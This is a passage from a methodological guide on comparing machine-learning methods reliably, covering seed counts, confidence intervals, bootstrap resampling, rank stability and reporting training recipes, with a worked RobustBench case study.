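where r is the correlation between paired scores. Pairing helps when a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this with 50 shared seeds per method.

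Three seeds are rarely enough to rank two methods. In a pilot experiment on training language models, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) found paired differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three favour the same method, but the 95% interval for their mean runs from −0.023 to 0.069. With three seeds, a test based on every way of flipping the signs of the differences can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, and it needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05.

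Failure rates also need an interval. If five runs out of five avoid collapse, the standard Wilson interval puts the true success rate between 57% and 100%. If 50 out of 50 do, the interval is 93% to 100%. Li, Liang and colleagues saw no instability in three TRADES runs with a decaying learning rate, but the true rate of instability could still have been as high as 56%.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest reporting how often method A beats method B in a pair of runs. They call A better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements and gave false positives about 5% of the time. Comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and gave false positives about 10% of the time.

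The 75% threshold measures a gap relative to noise, so a gap can pass it without being large enough to matter to users. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, the threshold is a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. If the standard deviation across seeds is only 0.18 points, a lead of 0.17 points would count as meaningful, though few users would care about it.

### How many runs a gap requires

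A rough formula gives the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% level:

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of one run's score, and the runs are unpaired. In the earlier example, s is 12 when each agent has 20 test episodes.

| Comparison | s | Gap to detect | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
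| Adversarially trained classifiers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Agents | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| Agents | 12 | 5 | 91 |

The formula is too optimistic below about five runs, because so few runs give a poor estimate of s. Five seeds are a sensible minimum for classifiers with stable training, but are often far too few for agents. At the spread Le and Cao found for digits, detecting even the largest gain in their survey would take about 135 runs per method. Bouthillier and colleagues arrive at 29 runs for their 75% criterion, with a 5% chance of missing a real improvement.

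Comparing more methods makes a false positive more likely. Five methods make ten pairs, so a strict correction would test each pair at the 0.5% level to keep the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends either this correction or a limit on the expected share of significant results that are false.

### A few runs on each of many tasks

Few groups have the compute to train every agent 91 times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied what researchers can conclude from fewer runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much the published summaries would vary from one set to another.

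Researchers usually reported the median score over the games, from three or five runs of each. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could give medians that differed by 20%. The median also changed systematically with the number of runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median shifted by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over DrQ(ε).

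They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median for the same precision. For the interval they use a bootstrap, which treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
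2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn scores over all games.
3. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two methods, the researcher calculates the difference between them in step 2. The bootstrap worked well with ten runs per game but with three runs gave intervals that were too narrow. It is also less useful for a single task, since five scores allow only 126 distinct resamples.

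Applying these tools to published results weakened many claims. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, the method UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating prioritised level replay on a randomly chosen game, although the paper introducing UCB-DrAC had reported an improvement.

### Averages that hide failed runs

The interquartile mean can discard the failures, which is a drawback in robustness studies. Suppose eight agents score 10, 12, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90. The mean is 66.5, but the interquartile mean is 83 because it excludes the two failed agents along with the two best.

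Scores from repeated training runs often don't follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, and only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with one. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean.

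A confidence interval narrows as runs accumulate, but the share of failed runs stays the same, so the interval doesn't describe the spread between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend also reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. Ranking algorithms by a percentile instead of the mean can change their order. Over 48 tasks, the algorithm TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher mean than its predecessor TD-MPC (40.0% to 39.2% of the maximum score), but a lower 5th percentile (32.6% to 33.7%).

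Estimating a 5th percentile well takes many runs. If 30% of runs fail, a study with five runs will see no failures 17% of the time, and one with ten runs will see none 3% of the time. A study with few runs should report every score.

### The median agent in the ATLA paper

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and task because results varied widely between runs. They attacked every agent in four ways, ranked the agents by their lowest return, and selected the median agent. They then trained 100 to 200 adversaries for the strongest attack, which they ran only on this agent. Their main table gives the median agent's mean return over 50 episodes, with the standard deviation between episodes.

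This is much better than reporting the best agent, and it saves a lot of computation. But the table doesn't show how much the 21 agents differed or how many failed, and readers could easily mistake the standard deviation for variation between training runs. On Walker2d, for instance, the table lists 3,219 ± 1,132 for ATLA and 3,239 ± 894 for ATLA-SA. With 50 episodes each, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 204, so it isn't even evidence that one of these two agents is better.

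The agent that ranks in the middle of the 21 under the four ranking attacks may not rank there under the strongest attack, which can lower returns much further. For PPO with memory on HalfCheetah, the lowest mean return under the four attacks was 2,899, but the strongest attack reduced the mean return to −886.

The researchers already had scores for all 21 agents under the four attacks that need less compute, so they could have reported more without further training. For each of those attacks, the range from the 6th to the 16th of the sorted scores is a 97% confidence interval for the median. To check the ranking under the strongest attack, they could have run it on a few more agents from each group.

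### Reused images in few-shot tests

In few-shot learning, a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Each evaluation episode is a small classification task. A typical episode uses 100 images, with five labelled images and 15 test images for each of five classes. Researchers usually draw hundreds of episodes from one dataset and calculate a confidence interval as if the episodes were independent.

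Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that these tasks reuse the same images. The test part of DTD, a set of texture photographs, has 840 images, so drawing 600 tasks uses each one about 71 times on average. The interval therefore measures how much the score would vary with new tasks from the same images, not with new images.

They recalculated the intervals using each image at most once:

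| Dataset | Test images | Interval with reuse | Interval without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | ±0.88 | ±1.89 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

These figures are for one classifier built on CLIP, a pre-trained image model. The interval narrows on the largest dataset because that dataset has enough images for many more than 600 separate tasks.

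Pairing, which means testing both methods on the same tasks, recovers much of the precision lost without reuse. It raised the number of conclusive comparisons between methods from 57 to 94 out of 135. In one traffic-sign comparison, a method that was significantly better with reuse was significantly worse in the paired test. Average scores on that dataset also fell by several points without reuse, so the two procedures may have tested different mixes of images.

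The same problem arises when researchers test agents for many episodes on a few hand-designed mazes.

### Comparing whole rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the fraction of all pairs of methods that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the fraction that are in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

Suppose five methods have these robust accuracies under two schedules, each with a standard error of 0.2 across seeds. The last two columns give the share of resamples in which each method comes first, assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve:

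| Method | Stepwise (%) | Cosine (%) | First under stepwise | First under cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.4 | 52.6 | 75% | 8% |
| B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 23% | 92% |
| C | 51.9 | 52.1 | 2% | 0% |
| D | 51.0 | 51.1 | 0% | 0% |
| E | 50.2 | 51.3 | 0% | 0% |

The order is A, B, C, D, E under stepwise decay and B, A, C, E, D under cosine. Two of the ten pairs switch, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. With only five methods, two random orders would agree at least this well 12% of the time. Tau also gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top, so a report should say which pairs switched.

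The shares in the last columns overstate the evidence that the schedule decides the winner. A's lead over B changes from 0.2 to −0.4, but this change of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.4, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for E and D, whose gap changes by 1.0 points. Computing tau between two sets of seeds under one schedule, and comparing it with tau between schedules, would show how much disagreement chance alone produces.

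A researcher can calculate each method's share of first places from real data by resampling the training runs, ranking the methods on each resample and counting how often each one comes first. If the claim is also meant to cover new test images, each resample should also draw a new set of images and use it for every method.

Several papers apply this approach to test items. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew half of its 899 questions and ranked language models on them. The order of the top ten had an average tau of 0.89 with their order on the full set, and the leader stayed first in 94% of draws. Some of this agreement is automatic because each half is part of the full set. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), resampling the prompts showed that the data could identify the least reproducible model but not the most reproducible one.

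Shares from an ordinary bootstrap are unreliable when methods are nearly tied, because a tiny change in score can swap their ranks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses this by drawing fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains. It reports each model's probability of holding each rank and its range of plausible ranks. Models whose ranges overlap form a tier. In the stepwise example, a report could put A and B in the top tier instead of naming a winner.

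The resampling also has to include every source of randomness that affects the claim. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair software, tested how often its 95% rank intervals contained the right answer. An early version resampled only the final stage of the evaluation, and its intervals contained the right answer 81% of the time. Adding the model seed and three other sources of uncertainty raised the figure to 95%.

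## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

Readers can judge whether a ranking depends on the training recipe only if the paper gives the full recipe for every method, including baselines. Most of this information is already in configuration files and logs when the experiments finish.

### What to report

| Item | What to state | Error that its absence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Rule, warm-up, peak, time and size of each cut, final rate | Someone reruns the method at another length with the wrong rates |
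| Training budget | Epochs, updates, images processed, attack steps and computing time; for agents, steps and episodes, with the adversary's listed separately | A method looks cheap in one unit and is expensive in another |
| Other settings | Batch size, weight decay, augmentation, weight averaging | The method gets credit for a better setting |
| Curriculum | Starting difficulty, rule for changing it, pace | Readers can't separate the order of training from its average difficulty |
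| Checkpoint rule | Which checkpoint, and the data and attack that selected it | One method's best checkpoint competes with another's last |
| Tuning | Settings, ranges and number of trials for each method | A longer search looks like a better method |
| Seeds | Number of runs, what each seed controls, every run's score | A lucky run passes for a typical one |
| Evaluation | Attack, limit and number of images, or conditions and episodes per run | A weak test inflates a score, or episodes pass for training runs |
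| Learning curves | Clean and robust scores throughout training, for every run | A collapse or a change of leader goes unnoticed |

If a setting depends on training length, the paper should give the rule for choosing it, not just one value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3 for training sets of up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. Someone who copied the rate from a 10-million-image run to a 300-million-image run would start at three times the intended value.

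The training budget needs several units because the usual shorthand, the number of generated images, can mislead. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) trained one network with 20 million generated images and another of the same design with 50 million. The first network trained for longer. It ran for 2,400 epochs and processed 120 million images, counting repeats, while the second ran for 1,600 epochs and processed 80 million. The first also scored slightly higher under AutoAttack, 67.31% to 67.17%.

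A standard deviation means little unless the paper reports what varied. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained each version of a ResNet-50 three times, tested each trained network three times, and reported the spread of the nine scores. Because they explain this, readers know each figure comes from three training runs, not nine.

Castro recommends that reports on agents also state the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, for both training and evaluation. Agents usually learn with a factor below 1, but researchers score them on total undiscounted reward, so the score differs slightly from what the agent learned to maximise. Atari studies should also state how many frames each action lasts, how many frames the agent sees at once, and which games they include. Castro shows that the ranking of two standard algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, can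 change greatly with the choice of games.

Publishing code helps but doesn't replace the list, because results can depend on software versions and on small choices in the test. In 2022, Croce and colleagues removed an unnecessary resizing step from RobustBench's ImageNet corruption test, and the top two models changed places.

### A filled-in example

In this invented comparison, both methods train the one-legged Hopper robot with PPO under randomised physics. Method B adds an adversary that alters the robot's observations.

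| Item | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's training steps | 4,096,000 | 2,048,000 |
| Adversary's training steps | 0 | 2,048,000 |
| Agent's rounds of learning (2,048 steps each) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent's training episodes | 7,900 | 6,300 |
| Computing time per run | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, falling in a straight line to 0 at round 2,000 | 0.0003, falling in a straight line to 0 at round 1,000 |
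| Discount factor | 0.99 in training, 1 in evaluation | Same |
| Randomised physics | Gravity and motor strength within 20% of normal | Same |
| Curriculum | None | Adversary's limit rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.075 over 500 rounds, then stays there |
| Checkpoint | Last | Last |
| Tuning | 20 random trials; learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0012 | 20 random trials; same range, and a rise lasting 250, 500 or 750 rounds |
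| Final runs | 10 new seeds | 10 new seeds |
| Evaluation | 50 episodes per run under a newly trained attack, at most 1,000 steps each | Same |
| Score of each run, sorted | 31, 35, 38, 40, 41, 43, 44, 46, 48, 54 | 12, 45, 49, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 60, 68 |
| Mean score | 42 | 51 |
| Learning curves | Normal and attacked return every 50 rounds, in a data file | Same |

A paper that reports only the means might announce a 9-point lead for B. The individual scores show that nine of B's runs did well and one failed. That failure widens the 95% interval for the difference to between −2 and 20 points, so ten runs aren't enough to tell which method has the higher average. B might still suit someone who can train several agents and keep the best, but the failure might worry someone who can train only one.

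The budget rows show that the methods used the same amount of simulation and that B's agent had half as much practice as A's, so extra practice can't explain B's higher average.

### What RobustBench and NeurIPS ask for

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. It also lists the architecture, the publication venue and whether the model used extra data, and it includes a warning if AutoAttack may be unreliable for that model. Short notes add details such as the number of generated images. The table has no columns for epochs, learning rate, batch size, checkpoint rule, tuning or seeds.

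RobustBench's submission process doesn't collect these details either. Its instructions, copied on the research software index Ecosyste.ms, include a sample record with fields for the paper, dataset, architecture, attack limit, additional data, number of forward passes, clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and the robust accuracy that the paper reported. For a model by Rice and colleagues, the AutoAttack accuracy is 53.42% and the reported robust accuracy is 58%. Researchers can also send their checkpoint only to the organisers, in which case outsiders can't repeat the test.

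RobustBench is much stricter about evaluation. According to Croce and colleagues, it accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. It also accepts attacks designed for a particular model. One of these cut MeanSparse's accuracy from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%, which put the model second instead of first.

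These rules suit a list of robust models, but readers who want to rank training methods have to look up the recipes in the papers.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks researchers in its 2025 checklist whether their paper gives the training details needed to understand its results, including hyperparameters and how they chose them. It also asks about error bars, the source of variation they cover, and computing resources. Researchers may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the computing needed for repeated runs. NeurIPS doesn't specifically ask how many tuning trials each method received or how researchers selected checkpoints, so a paper can satisfy the checklist and still compare a heavily tuned method with a lightly tuned one.

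### How to check a published comparison

1. Write the claim as one sentence, including the dataset, attack and training length. If it concerns particular trained models and not the methods that produced them, check only the evaluation.
2. Put the recipes side by side, using the paper, its appendix and its configuration files. Mark missing values as missing instead of assuming defaults. Note whether the researchers trained the baseline themselves or copied its score.
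3. Mark every setting that differs, or that is missing for either method.
4. Look for measurements of how much each mismatch matters, preferably on the same dataset and a similar network. Compare these effects with the published gap, and check their direction. A mismatch that favours the losing method can't explain the winner's lead.
5. Find the cheapest rerun whose possible results would lead to different conclusions. It may be enough to test released checkpoints again, retrain only the baseline, or repeat the comparison on a smaller network.

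### Fourth and fifth place on RobustBench

In the April 2026 table, Peng and colleagues' best model is fourth with 71.07% and Wang and colleagues' is fifth with 70.69%. Peng and colleagues claim that their architecture is more robust. They made a wide residual network deeper and narrower, widened its first layer, and added blocks that adjust the strength of each feature channel.

| | Fifth place (Wang) | Fourth place (Peng) |
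|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-70-16 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 |
| Parameters | 267 million | 267 million |
| Activation function | SiLU | SiLU |
| Generated training images | 50 million | 50 million |
| Epochs | 2,000 | Not stated |
| Batch size | 1,024 | Not stated |
| Learning rate | Cosine schedule, 0.2 | Not stated |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 93.25 | 93.27 |

Peng and colleagues say they used Wang and colleagues' training method. They report 400 epochs and a batch size of 512 for their runs with one million generated images, but they report neither number for the run with 50 million. Their baseline for that run has exactly the clean and AutoAttack scores that Wang and colleagues published, so they probably tested the released model instead of training their own.

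The gap is 0.38 points, or 38 test images out of 10,000. Several measured effects are larger:

| Change | Effect on AutoAttack accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Doubling both batch size and epochs, for a smaller network (Wang) | +0.61 |
| Using a smaller network and more images for the same computation (Bartoldson) | +0.90 |
| Peng's retraining of Wang's large network with one million images | −0.52 |
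| Peng's retraining of Wang's smaller network with one million images | −1.69 |

The second row compares the third-placed model with the fifth. Bartoldson and colleagues kept to Wang and colleagues' computing budget but used a network with 79 million parameters, and reached 71.59%. Their generated images were also slightly better, so the new balance between network size and data may not explain the whole gain.

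The last two rows are the most revealing because both teams report the same batch size and the same numbers of generated images and epochs. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller network five times and got 63.35% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Peng and colleagues got 61.66%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The activation function may explain it. Wang and colleagues used SiLU, a smooth function, whereas Peng and colleagues use ReLU by default and propose switching to SiLU as one of their improvements. If Peng and colleagues' baseline used ReLU, part of their reported gain comes from a change that Wang and colleagues had already made.

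Setting the new architecture against Wang and colleagues' published scores shows how much this could matter. All these runs used one million generated images:

| Dataset and network | New architecture (%) | Lead over Peng's baseline | Lead over Wang's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 65.11 | 3.45 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.33 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 37.24 | 2.98 | 1.59 |
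| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 38.73 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The new architecture leads in every row, but its lead shrinks by 40% to 96%. The last column may make it look worse than it is, because if some other difference in Peng and colleagues' code lowered all their scores, their architecture would also have scored higher in Wang and colleagues' code.

The 0.38-point gap shows that the fourth-placed model withstood AutoAttack on slightly more of these images, but it is weak evidence that the model would do better on new ones. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% interval of −0.9 to 1.6 points for the difference. A paired test would find a significant difference only if the two models had different results on fewer than about 375 images, and separately trained networks could easily differ on more. The gap is even weaker evidence about the architecture, because the epochs and batch size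 may differ and each large network has only one published score.

Both checkpoints are public, so anyone can run AutoAttack on them and compare the results image by image. This would test the claim about the two models with the least compute. The first step in testing the claim about architecture is to ask Peng and colleagues for the missing settings, which takes no compute.

The next step would be to retrain the smaller networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the computation for adversarial training of wide residual networks as

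$$\text{operations} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images processed. Wang and colleagues' large run processed 100 million images and needed about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A run of the smaller network, with 37 million parameters and 20 million images, needs about a thirty-sixth of that. Three seeds for each architecture, all with SiLU and in the same code, would therefore take about a sixth of the computation of one large run. If the new architecture's lead disappeared, the activation function or the code would be the likely explanation for the original gain.

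The smaller runs can't show which architecture is better at full size. With one million generated images, the new architecture's lead over Peng and colleagues' baselines fell from 3.45 points at 37 million parameters to 2.88 at 67 million and 1.31 at 267 million. The useful full-size test that takes the least compute is to retrain the standard network once with Peng and colleagues' code and settings. A score of 71% or more would suggest that the training recipe explains the gap. A score near 70.7% would make the architecture a more likely explanation, but confirming such a small difference would take runs with several seeds.

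### A minimum for small budgets

Many researchers don't have the compute to repeat large runs. Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training took too much compute for them to report a standard deviation for every experiment, and Peng and colleagues ran the 50-million-image experiment only on CIFAR-10. Requiring five full-size runs per method for every ranking would limit such work to a few well-funded laboratories.

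But cost is a poor reason to leave out the recipe, the tuning ranges or the learning curves, which require no further training. For reruns, the minimum can depend on how much computation is available beyond one full-size run of each method:

| Extra computation | Minimum | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Publish the full recipe, logs, checkpoints and results for each image or episode | One trained model did better than another on this test |
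| About a tenth | Also train a small version of each method with three seeds and the same code | The method helps at the smaller size |
| As much again | Also retrain both methods at full size with a new seed, giving the baseline the same tuning | The lead appeared in both full-size pairs of runs |
| Four times as much or more | Use at least five seeds per method, and add a second schedule or training length if possible | The method is better under the recipes tested |

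Wang and colleagues' five runs of the smaller network are a good example of a check that needs little computation. Together they took about 14% as much as the large run, and they were needed to show that Peng and colleagues' lower baseline was unlikely to be due to chance.

A group that can't do any full-size runs can still make a sound comparison by training both methods at two or three smaller sizes. If one method's lead shrinks as the networks grow, as it did for Peng and colleagues' architecture, the paper should limit its claim to the sizes tested.
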